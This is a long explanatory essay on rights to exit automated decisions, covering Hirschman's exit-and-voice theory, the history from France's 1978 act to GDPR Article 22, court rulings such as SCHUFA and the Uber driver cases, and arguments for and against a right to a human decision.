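# Exit rights for people subject to decisions by AI systems

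## What it means to leave an automated decision

Lenders, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use software to make or prepare decisions about who gets a loan, whose benefits stop, who gets an interview and whose account stays open. An exit right lets the person affected (the decision subject) escape such a decision, either by leaving the organisation that uses the software (the deployer) or by staying and having a human decide instead. France enacted an early form of this right in 1978, and the European Union has had one since 1995. How useful the right is depends partly on whether the person has anywhere else to go and whether the human can change the result in practice.

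A case from Finland illustrates what a person might want from leaving an automated decision. A man applied for credit to pay for an online purchase, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down based on a statistical score. The score combined his gender, age, language and place of residence, and the company did not assess his own finances, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. Men got fewer points than women because men default more often, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, a woman or a Swedish speaker with otherwise the same details would have passed.

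### Four ways out of one refusal

The applicant might have wanted to go to another lender. He might have wanted an opt-out, the chance to tell Svea Ekonomi, before it scored him, not to use its system on his application. He might have wanted a human alternative, in which a loan officer decides from the start whether to grant the same credit. Or he might have settled for human review, in which a loan officer reconsiders the system's refusal.

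An opt-out is a choice to refuse an automated decision, which is different from a human alternative, a service that somebody has to staff. A lender could honour every opt-out by declining to process the application at all, leaving the applicant to go elsewhere. A bank whose branch staff decide on loans offers a human alternative to anyone who walks in, without anybody formally opting out. Human review comes later than either, after the applicant has been refused, and the reviewer starts from the computer's answer.

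Going elsewhere ends the relationship with the deployer, while an opt-out, a human alternative or a review preserves it and is meant to take the machine out of the decision. The distinction matters when designing a right because the two kinds of exit have different requirements. A person can leave a deployer without its permission, but needs a rival with acceptable terms and the means to switch. Leaving only the machine requires the deployer's cooperation, because it must employ people who can decide and give them the information and authority to do so. Neither kind of exit guarantees the other, since the next lender may also use software, and a loan officer who replaces the software will still apply the same lending policy.

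A human decision-maker would not have been enough in the Finnish case either. A loan officer with only the points table would presumably have refused the man again. His income and debts would have given her something new to judge.

### When software decides and when it advises

Whether someone has an automated decision to leave depends on what people do in making it. In a solely automated decision, no person has any meaningful involvement. The Finnish Data Protection Ombudsman classified Svea Ekonomi's online credit service as solely automated, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, from the EDPB, the joint board of Europe's data protection authorities. An advisory system produces a score, a ranking or a warning, and a person then decides. That person's involvement is meaningful only if they have the information, authority and time to reach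 a different result.

Someone who asks for a human to decide instead of Svea Ekonomi's system is asking for something the process lacks. But a borrower whose loan officer has a score on the screen is already dealing with a human, and may instead want, for example, an officer who has not seen the score or one who has enough time to disagree with it.

In practice, it is hard to say which decisions are automated. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, pointed out that on a very strict reading almost no decision is solely automated, since people write the programs. A rule about automated decisions would then cover almost nothing. He proposed asking whether a person actively exercises any real influence on the outcome. If an official signs off a computer's result without assessing it, the decision is automated. Whether output called "advice" counts as an automated decision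 depends on whether the organisation is likely to act on it.

*Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, a 2022 White House policy text, describes a patient who went without pain relief because of a system's error. Even after she tracked down an explanation for the problem, her doctors were afraid to override the system, although they were qualified and had every professional reason to decide for themselves.

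The human decision-maker can also sit in another organisation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes scores that banks use when they consider loans. When a rejected applicant challenged her score, SCHUFA argued that the bank was responsible for the decision and that SCHUFA had made none itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed and held that the scoring was itself an automated decision (law firm TLT, *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*). The ruling covers cases where lenders "drew strongly" on the scores (Law Society of Ireland, *Ruling to concern service-providers using AI*, 2024). So an applicant who deals only with a bank may also need to exit a decision made by a second organisation that she never chose.

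### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most discussion of leaving as a remedy goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked how firms and other organisations recover when their performance slips. He used "exit" to mean dissatisfied customers or members leaving, and "voice" to mean their complaining to management, to a higher authority, or to anyone who will listen.

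When people leave, the organisation loses revenue, so managers learn that something is wrong but have to work out what. A complaint can identify the fault, such as a credit score that counts an applicant's mother tongue, but complaining takes effort, and people do it only if they think it might work. Exit also works best in moderation. In Hirschman's account, a firm needs some alert customers, whose departure warns it of a problem, and some inert ones, whose continued custom pays for fixing it. If every competitor has the same defect, exit may give no warning at all, because each firm replaces the unhappy customers it loses with those leaving its rivals, and no firm's revenue falls.

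In the theory, exit and voice also affect each other, since a credible threat to leave makes a complaint stronger. Suppose a customer brings a bank €300 a year and resolving her complaint would cost €100. The bank does better to resolve it if she can leave, but if she can't, it keeps the €300 whatever it does. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach formalised this reasoning with game theory in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*. In his model, exit is costly, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is also costly, but it gives members a share of the surplus from avoiding exit.

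Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are often the ones whose complaints would have been most effective. In Hirschman's example, competition from lorries made reform of the Nigerian railway less likely. The shippers who switched were the customers who might have forced the railway to improve, and public money cushioned it against the lost revenue, so their departure put little pressure on it. On this view, the availability of exit makes people less willing to develop voice but makes the voice they do use more effective. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from case to case. With automated decisions, the worry is that if confident, well-informed people opt out first, everyone else will be left with a system that has lost its best critics.

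Loyalty, in this theory, is an attachment that makes members slower to leave and more willing to complain. It gives the organisation time to recover and its most demanding members a reason to stay and argue, but only while they could still leave. Few borrowers are likely to feel much loyalty to a scoring system. Many may stay with a lender because moving costs too much (lock-in), and they can look loyal in the lender's figures even though they cannot threaten to leave.

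Hirschman's theory needs some care here because he wrote about customers and members, and a decision subject is often neither. The Finnish applicant never became a customer. Svea Ekonomi's system had already rejected him, so the company lost no business it wanted when he turned away. Other people don't know there is anything to leave. Bygrave imagined a bank's automated service offering a man a loan on terms that seem good, while ignoring some facts about his life that would have earned him a larger loan on better terms. Because he is content, he neither leaves nor complains, and the bank gets no feedback.

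Official voice, rather than exit, corrected the Finnish lender. After conciliation failed, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the country's equality tribunal, which found direct multiple discrimination and ordered a conditional fine of €100,000. The FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, drew the ruling to other banks' attention. The effect on the industry seems to have been partial, since FIN-FSA (2026) reported in April that some credit institutions had still not checked the criteria in their scoring models against equality law.

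What leaving would mean also varies with the setting:

- In credit, it usually means applying to another lender, whose software may or may not see the applicant differently.
- In welfare, the agency has no competitor, so anyone who leaves it goes without the benefit.
- In employment, a job applicant can try other firms, but an employee who quits to escape a software rating gives up a wage.
- On platforms, closing an account takes minutes, but the user may leave behind contacts, customers or years of reviews.

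### From the French act of 1978 to the Blueprint of 2022

The legal idea began with a scandal in 1974, when the French press revealed SAFARI, a government project to use the social security number as a single identifier across all public records. People feared that the state could then connect everything it held on them. The government set up a commission of inquiry, and Parliament passed a data protection act on 6 January 1978. CNIL's *Rapport de la Commission nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés* (1980), the first report of the regulator that the act created, reproduces the opening articles. Article 2 barred courts from basing an assessment of human conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public bodies and private firms could use such processing, but not as the sole basis. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information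 and reasoning behind automated results used against them, which in Hirschman's terms is a guarantee of voice.

The French government's 1976 bill covered only courts and public administration, but Parliament extended it to private decisions. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) uses the parliamentary report to explain the legislators' reasons. They had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They accepted that human decisions were fallible too. Few automated decision systems existed, so they were legislating largely for the future.

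For some years hardly anyone followed the French example. The German state of Hesse had passed the first known data protection law in 1970 without such a rule, and the Council of Europe's data protection treaty of 1981 had none either. The European Commission took up the French idea in 1990, in a draft that closely tracked the wording of Article 2. The Commission argued that people lose the ability to influence institutions that decide solely on their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that officials may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective.

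Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal effects on the person or significantly affected them, and that rested on data processing meant to evaluate things like creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. A contract or a national law could justify an exception, generally with safeguards such as a chance for the person to give their point of view.

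Article 15 was weaker than the French rule because, as Bygrave observed, it did not itself ban anything. A country could comply by letting people object, and automated decisions could then continue for everyone who didn't. Even a successful objection only required the deployer to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2016, and its Article 22 now contains the right. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which CJEU (2023) quoted in the SCHUFA case. Similar provisions have since appeared outside Europe, including in China's data protection law of 2021 and an African Union convention. The international lawyer Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, argues that a human right to a human decision is emerging, though he concedes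 that its content is unsettled. Some legal texts ban certain decisions, some let people opt out, and some provide an appeal.

The United States government proposed its own version in October 2022, in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. One of its five principles, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", calls for a way to opt out in favour of a human alternative, and for timely human help when a system fails. Among the harms that motivated it, the White House cited a large corporation whose automated system fired workers with no human review or appeal. The Blueprint was never binding and gave nobody an enforceable right. The Hill reported at its release that it had no enforcement mechanism and that companies could adopt or ignore it. It is now on the archived Biden White House website as a statement of a past administration's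 policy. It also promised an opt-out only "where appropriate", and left open which decisions should carry one.

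## Deciding which decisions should carry a right to exit

Anyone who drafts an exit right has to decide which decisions it covers, a question the Blueprint left open. A spam filter and a benefits agency's fraud detector both make automated decisions about people, but hardly anyone would pay for a human alternative to the spam filter. Supporters of exit rights appeal to dignity, freedom from unchecked power, errors that software can't detect, and the legitimacy of decisions that people can challenge. These reasons support exit rights for different decisions, and some support a right to complain better than a right to leave.

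### Being answered by a person

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) argues that a decision by someone who can answer for it has value in itself. He thinks this value would be lost if AI tools replaced judges, even if the tools always ruled in line with the law and gave the reasons that had really produced their rulings. A human judge commits herself to upholding the law and to the particular ruling she gives, and the parties can hold her to both, whereas software makes no commitments. Tasioulas thinks people value this answerability even when they lose, which would help explain why litigants with poor prospects still want their day in court.

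Tasioulas accepts that people answer for the software too, since somebody chose the training data and somebody decided to use the tool. But he thinks that answering to everyone a system affects, as its designers do, differs from standing behind a decision about one person. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom he discusses, sees no value in that difference itself. For Volokh, a judge's sense of responsibility is useful because it leads to fair and sound rulings, and it would be enough if AI rulings were more persuasive and cost less. Evidence about results can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether anything besides results matters. Tasioulas also leaves open how much accuracy we should give up for answerability.

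Tasioulas's argument probably weakens as decisions become less like judging. A benefits agency that accuses a claimant of fraud holds her to a standard of conduct, and she can reasonably want a person to answer for the accusation. A lender that turns down an applicant because it expects missed payments isn't accusing him of anything. And a loan officer who reads the refusal off a points table is hardly answerable in Tasioulas's sense, since she is only passing on a result.

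Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, applies dignity more widely. AI systems feel no empathy and cannot regard someone as more than a collection of data points, which he suggests could justify human rights rules about automated authority, however well it works. He would also consider keeping human contact available in treatment, education, care and child-rearing for those who object to dealing only with AI. But he notes that people may have good reasons to insist on AI where it performs better than humans, for instance in health care or in paying benefits promptly.

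Some people may find it more dignified to deal with a machine. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq points out that welfare recipients face heavy stigma, and an algorithmic interface might spare them some of it. He also mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. If people differ this much, dignity is a better argument for giving them a choice than for putting a human in charge of every case.

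### What people say they want

The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, says that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even when they know the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. She is drawing on professional experience and gives no sample or measured effect. People awaiting sentence may also prefer a human because they hope for mercy.

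Other evidence also suggests that people prefer human decision-makers. In a 2018 survey by the consultancy Accenture, which Huq cites, a majority of patients preferred treatment by a doctor in person to virtual care, though that question is at least as much about being in the same room as about who decides. People in Flint, Michigan, acted on the preference. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The people who took over the decisions found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

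People often prefer human decision-makers when they don't know whether humans or AI systems perform better, and they tend to react more strongly to an algorithm's mistake than to a person's. These attitudes may not last, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may in time ask for AI to make government decisions. These findings don't show how many extra errors people would accept in return for a human decision-maker, which is the figure that would help a designer most. A deployer could find out by telling a sample of applicants both error rates and letting them choose. Without such a test, stated preferences are better evidence of how many people would use an exit than of whether they should have one.

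### Power that nobody checks

The republican tradition in political philosophy treats freedom as the absence of domination. On Philip Pettit's version, you are free only if others are unable to interfere with you at will, however friendly or hostile they are. A driver may earn his living through a platform that can close his account at any time, for any reason. Even if the platform never does, he will think twice before refusing a bad job or joining a protest, because his income depends on the company's goodwill.

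Exit can reduce this dependence. If the driver can move to a rival and keep his ratings, the threat to close his account is much weaker. If he can't move, he might get some protection from a person who must apply known rules and can restore the account. Philosophers have described recourse, the ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, in similar terms. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarises this work as saying that a person should be able to reliably reverse such decisions across a range of circumstances, not just escape one of them.

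The argument does not specifically favor human decision-makers, however. A caseworker with wide discretion and no supervisor can dominate a claimant more thoroughly than software that applies a published rule to everyone. A limit on what the decision-maker may do protects the claimant, provided somebody independent enforces it.

Huq shares the worry about power but doubts that an individual right does much to limit it. He writes that it takes "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals under pressure from a state or company to use a right in a way that shifts the balance of power. He cites half a century of American criminal procedure, in which officials found other ways to exert influence when defendants gained rights. He would rather break up concentrated power directly or redistribute the gains from it. That may well be better where it is politically possible, but the driver needs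 his account back before such reforms could take effect.

### Facts the model never had

An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq, who retells the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, calls this perhaps the most powerful worry behind the right.

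Software's record of a person may be wrong, as Taylor's was. Or the record may be correct but have no place for the fact that matters, such as that an applicant's income fell last year because she was nursing her father and that she has since gone back to work. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be quantified, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. In either case, the decision subject may know something the deployer doesn't, and an exit lets her act on it.

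A deployer can also get difficult cases to a human by having the system refer any case in which its confidence is low. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more referrals improve the system's performance on the cases it keeps but use up limited human effort. People don't need to be confident or well informed to benefit from automatic referral. But the system computes its confidence from the data it has, so it may compute high confidence for a wrong answer when a person's file contains somebody else's criminal record. Referral by the system and exit by the person are therefore likely to catch different mistakes, and a deployer serious about accuracy would probably want both.

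This argument holds only if the person knows or suspects that something is wrong and the human can use what she says. It supports exit most strongly for decisions that depend on messy personal circumstances, and hardly at all where the software already has every fact that the rules allow anyone to consider.

### Decisions that people can challenge

In 2020, the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated grades for about 175,000 students from coursework and historical data. According to Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, thousands signed a petition complaining of low scores, and students could not appeal the predictive part of the grade. Some of those grades may have been accurate, but students who objected to them still had no recourse.

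Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They model it on due process, American law on fair procedure. Recent US proposals had mostly favoured system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments, and Kaminski and Urban would add the individual right to these. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says people accept decisions when they can question them, get an impartial reconsideration within a set time, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. It adds that the provider shouldn't control which challenges go ahead.

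An explanation alone may do little to help a person contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the explanations computer scientists currently produce do not satisfy the right to contest in European law. It discusses predictive multiplicity, where models of similar overall accuracy give the same person different answers. If a rejected applicant learns that three equally good models would have accepted her, she has grounds to ask for a human review, because the refusal depended heavily on the deployer's choice of model.

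Legitimacy is mostly an argument for giving people a voice. It supports human review more clearly than an opt-out, because someone who opts out never has a machine decision to challenge. People might also accept a bad decision because the procedure was courteous. Their acceptance is worth having, but a deployer should not treat few challenges as proof that its decisions are right.

### Huq's case for a better machine

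Huq limits his argument to decisions in which the state gives people benefits or imposes burdens on them. He considers the reasons for a right to a human decision and finds none strong enough to support a general right.

He argues that machine-learning tools often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can do. He cites a study of arraignments for domestic violence, which estimated that machine-led decisions could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. He also finds that the law rarely protects a bare right to participate, although he admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to the view that the state's moral claim on citizens depends on participation. Finally, he observes that officials often give no reasons for their decisions, as when the US Supreme Court turns down appeals without explanation, while a system's designers at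 least settle their reasons in advance when they choose its aims and data.

His treatment of individual evidence is more complicated, and more useful for choosing between decisions. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The laptop's owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of the odds, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen turns out not to be blue, the owner's mistake needs no further explanation, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight, because her belief, unlike his, depends on the screen's actual color.

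Predicting whether someone will repay a loan has to rely on odds, but finding that someone has already committed fraud does not. If an agency penalises a claimant because she resembles past fraudsters, its evidence would be the same whether or not she had cheated, so the penalty gives her no reason to be honest. Huq doesn't think this justifies a general right, because most state uses of machine learning are predictions, the interest in deterrence belongs to the state, and a machine could also consider individual evidence. It is still a good reason to treat automated findings about someone's past conduct with more suspicion than forecasts.

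Michigan's unemployment benefits system, MiDAS, is a concrete example of the same point. Psyche reports that between 2013 and 2015 MiDAS tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and that roughly 85% of those tags were wrong. When people worked with the system in the same period, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. Huq comments that this is not much better than flipping a coin and asks whether any affordable method of detection works. That is fair, but the lower rate still means about 41 fewer false accusations for every 100 people accused. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same essay, that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Perhaps both are true, and human involvement helps mainly when the tool is very bad, which a deployer may not know.

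Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He would enforce this mainly through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because individual complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture. He would also exclude machines from decisions that have too little data, have no measurable outcome to predict (he mentions teacher evaluation), or involve ethical judgement. So he too wants people to decide some cases, but he would settle which ones in advance rather than let individuals request a human decision.

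The main problem with relying on this right alone is that an audit measures a tool's overall performance. A tool that gets 8% of cases wrong might pass comfortably, which would not help a woman whose file contains a stranger's debts. Audits can find patterns that no single applicant could see, such as the extra points for Swedish speakers in the Finnish case, but auditors would not think to look for some of the facts an applicant can report. Huq's proposal is convincing as an addition to exit, but much less so as a substitute.

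### Human bias and unequal use

Replacing software with an official does not in itself remedy discrimination. Huq notes that human decisions can produce the same unequal distribution of mistakes, possibly with more mistakes in total. But human decisions also contain a lot of what psychologists call noise, or unwanted variation, as when a judge is harsher because his football team lost at the weekend. Noise is unfair, but it matters for exit because a second official may well see a wrongly refused applicant differently. A consistent model will refuse her again on the same facts, and she may be refused everywhere if lenders share it.

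Adding an official at the end of the process may not provide this benefit. Solove and Matsumi point out that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. This is a reason to prefer a separate human decision where the deployer can afford one.

A more serious objection is that a right to exit could favour wealthier people. In Psyche, Huq imagines exam predictions that already favour wealthy schools. The families with the most money and know-how appeal most, and some win higher grades that their children don't deserve. Inflated grades that nobody contests stay in place. Errors could rise overall, and the remaining ones would fall more heavily on poorer students. Levesque (2024) calls elites' exemption from automated treatment "analog privilege", with examples that include premium human lawyers for the well-off and human content moderation for a select few.

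Levesque's examples also suggest a reply. Well-connected people already get human attention without a legal right to it, so abolishing the right would leave their privilege intact. A right open to everyone could narrow the gap if people can use it without money, confidence or a lawyer. A deployer can check whether it does by comparing the people who opt out with everyone subject to the system. If those who opt out are mostly people the software already treats well, the objection is correct in that setting.

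Individual exits may also displace collective control. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that rights to explanation and contest mostly let individuals correct or clarify outputs. They want communities to help set a system's objectives, data practices and acceptable risks, through bodies such as local AI councils and public audits. As with Hirschman's railway, letting individuals leave could reduce the protest that might have changed the system.

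Individual rights and collective control can work together. Kaminski and Urban want individual challenges alongside system-wide rules, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems, so that people harmed by a system in the same way could act together. One weakness of collective control is what Mushkani and colleagues call "participation-washing", where organisations invite people to take part without giving them any power. Collective control is also slow, so it is little use to someone whose benefits stopped months before a council meets.

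### How 5,000 opt-outs change the error count

A hypothetical example shows why it matters so much who opts out. An agency decides 100,000 cases a year. Its software gets 8% wrong and its staff would get 12% wrong, so full automation produces 8,000 errors. Suppose 5,000 people opt out and have a human decide their cases.

If those 5,000 people are a random sample, the software would have made 400 errors on their cases and the staff would make 600, so exit raises the total by 200, to 8,200. Suppose instead that they have unusual circumstances, and that the software errs on 30% of their cases while the staff still err on 12%. The software would have made 1,500 errors and the staff would make 600, so exit lowers the total by 900, to 7,100.

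In general, the change in errors is the number of people who leave multiplied by the difference between the human and machine error rates on their cases. The overall rates of 12% and 8% aren't enough to calculate it. The machine's 30% error rate on unusual cases isn't enough either, because people may also find those cases hard. If the staff got 28% of them wrong, exit would remove only 100 errors.

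Most real groups of people who opt out would include both ordinary and unusual cases. Suppose the agency has exactly 5,000 unusual cases, so the software makes 6,500 errors on the other 95,000, a rate of about 6.8%. If staff have a 12% error rate on all cases and 5,000 people leave, the total number of errors stays the same when about 22% of those people, or roughly 1,100, have unusual cases. If everyone who leaves is a confident person with an ordinary case, exit adds about 260 errors, which is the outcome Huq fears.

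| Who opts out (5,000 people) | Software's errors | Staff's errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 400 | 600 | +200 |
| All ordinary cases | about 342 | 600 | about +258 |
| All unusual cases | 1,500 | 600 | −900 |

These totals wrongly treat all errors alike. A wrongful refusal harms the person who chose a human decision-maker. If she knew both error rates and still preferred a human, there is a decent case for respecting her choice, as a doctor respects a patient who declines the treatment with better odds. Extra wrongful approvals are a much stronger reason to refuse a right to exit, because the harm falls on taxpayers, the lender's other customers, or whoever would otherwise have had the place.

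### A test for choosing

The arguments suggest five questions to ask about any type of decision.

| Question | Favours a right to exit | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: what does a mistake cost this person? | Income, housing, work, or an accusation of wrongdoing | A minor inconvenience |
| Reversibility: can a later correction undo the harm? | The harm lasts or arrives before any correction | The deployer can quickly restore what was lost |
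| Relative error: who errs more on the cases likely to leave? | Software misses facts that a person could use | Staff do worse on those same cases |
| Alternatives: can the person go elsewhere? | One provider, or rivals who decide in the same way | Several independent providers on similar terms |
| Cost to others: who else pays? | The person who leaves bears most of the risk | Delay, fraud or lost places fall on other people |

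Stakes should come first, because the other considerations hardly matter if the stakes are trivial. Stakes also depend on who is affected. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* observes that not everyone can withstand technology's failures, and a two-week delay that annoys one claimant may cause another to lose her tenancy. The case for exit is strong when the stakes are high, the person has no alternative and the harm would last, even if human decision-makers are somewhat less accurate. The burden on other people is the consideration most likely to defeat that case.

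Whether the AI or the human route makes more errors is the hardest question to answer in practice. A deployer can send a few hundred opt-out cases through both routes and compare the results with what happened later, but it never learns whether a loan applicant whom both routes refused would have repaid. It should also test the human route as it actually operates. *The right to human decision* warns that hybrid human-AI decision-makers will blur the distinction between the two routes. An official who consults a chatbot may have a different error rate from one who works without AI, and may not offer the independence that the applicant wanted.

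Stopping someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud is a strong case for a right to exit on almost every criterion. The claimant may lose her home, no other agency will pay her, and MiDAS shows how bad the software can be. But letting people opt out of screening would harm others, because real fraudsters would be the first to do so. This suggests letting the software screen everyone but requiring a human decision before any payment stops. An online loan for a television is a weaker case, at least while other lenders would judge the buyer independently. Job shortlisting falls in between. A rejection may deprive someone of a career step, but interview places are limited, and an easier human route would take them from other applicants.

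Ambulance dispatch is perhaps the clearest case against a right to exit, even though a caller's life may be at stake and the caller has no alternative service and no second chance. If callers could insist that a human rank their emergency from scratch, they would delay help for the other people waiting. Staff who can step in when the system fails, together with the audits that Huq recommends, would protect callers better.

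## Applying Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This is a general test, and EU data protection law does not list the decisions that meet it. The duty to respect this right falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which is usually the deployer.

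Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, software made it alone, and its effects are serious enough. The deployer then needs an exception, and must usually provide safeguards when using one.

### When a score is a decision

Since the SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21, December 2023), a credit agency's score can count as a decision, as a refusal letter does. The case involved a rejected loan applicant, OQ, who had asked the credit agency SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached her score. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself a decision.

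The Court read the word "decision" broadly and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It was also concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank to explain the logic, but the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had computed the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it to her.

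The Court set no percentage at which a lender "draws strongly" on a score. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who have a low score, the score in effect determines the outcome. If it refuses 60 and its loan officers approve the other 40 after checking their income, the score is probably one piece of evidence among several. The agency's own legal duties therefore depend on how its customers behave, so a careful agency would ask lenders how often they depart from its scores.

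### When a human takes the decision out of Article 22

Article 22 does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Joint guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require this person to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the result.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in April 2023, in three rulings on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. A British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported the drivers, who came from the United Kingdom and Portugal. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. It argued that specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had failed to show what the staff did or what qualifications they had, and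 nobody had heard from the drivers before their accounts were deactivated. It therefore considered the human involvement little more than symbolic.

The other two rulings were mainly about access to information. The court treated Uber's ride allocation and fare setting as automated decisions that Uber had to explain to drivers, and reached the same view of Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles. It also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrecy justified withholding explanations. In October 2023, a district court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully with the ruling in the cases of two drivers.

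After these rulings, a deployer that relies on human involvement should expect to have to prove it. At a minimum it needs records of who looked at each case, what they saw and how often they changed the result. (What makes a reviewer effective is a separate question, which comes up again with human review.)

Article 22 does not apply when a deployer's staff actually make the decisions. That is partly the point of the rule, but oddly, a person refused a loan by a conscientious but badly informed officer has no right under Article 22 to demand a human or contest the result, though she would have both rights if excellent software had refused her. She may also lose the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, although other EU rules may still entitle her to one.

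### Effects that are serious enough

Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. A decision has them if it ends a contract, refuses a statutory benefit or denies someone citizenship. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to identify. Under the 2018 guidelines, the relevant factors are how long the effect lasts, how far it changes a person's circumstances or choices, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. Most targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect. But someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans may go further into debt, and the guidelines give this as an example of a case where the effect could be significant.

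The same system may therefore fall under Article 22 for one person and outside it for another. This seems fair, but it is awkward for deployers, who have to classify the system before they know who will encounter it. They would be safer planning for the most exposed people they can reasonably expect.

Article 22 can apply even when little money is at stake. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice ruled on the basis that Article 22 applied. A phone contract matters for more than its price, since people need a phone for work, banking and dealing with public offices.

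### A ban, or a right that people must invoke

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 bans automated decisions unless an exception applies, or gives people a right to object, so that a deployer may automate until they do. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people, no exception applies, and 50 of them object. If the article is a ban, the lender has broken the law 10,000 times, but if it is a right to object, the lender only has to deal with the 50 objections.

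The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right to object rather than a ban. It speaks of a "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals, alongside rights that people have to exercise by making a request. The EU's 2016 directive on data processing by the police, adopted together with the GDPR, explicitly requires member states to prohibit comparable decisions, so the drafters could have written an explicit ban into Article 22 as well. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended this reading in 2021.

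The structure of Article 22 favours reading it as a ban on automated decisions, with exceptions. A deployer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention. If the basic rule also only let people ask for a human, the exceptions would hardly change anything. The data protection authorities read the article as a ban in their guidelines.

The Court settled the matter for practical purposes in SCHUFA, where it described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle and added that a person does not have to invoke it individually for a breach to occur. I think this is the better result for the people least able to protect themselves, such as Bygrave's contented borrower, who never learns that software overlooked facts in his favour. It also means that a deployer that no exception covers can't treat Article 22 as an opt-out, offering people an objection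 form while it continues to automate decisions about everyone who doesn't object.

### Contract, law and consent

The three exceptions in Article 22 cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Most commercial deployers would like to rely on the contract exception, but it covers only decisions that are "necessary" for the contract. The 2018 guidelines interpret this narrowly, so a deployer can't use the exception if it could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. They say automation may be necessary for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically shortlist candidates without software. Necessity is harder for a lender to show, since banks decided on loans for centuries without software. The lender can argue that no human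 could give an answer within seconds, but then it has to show that the contract needs an answer that fast.

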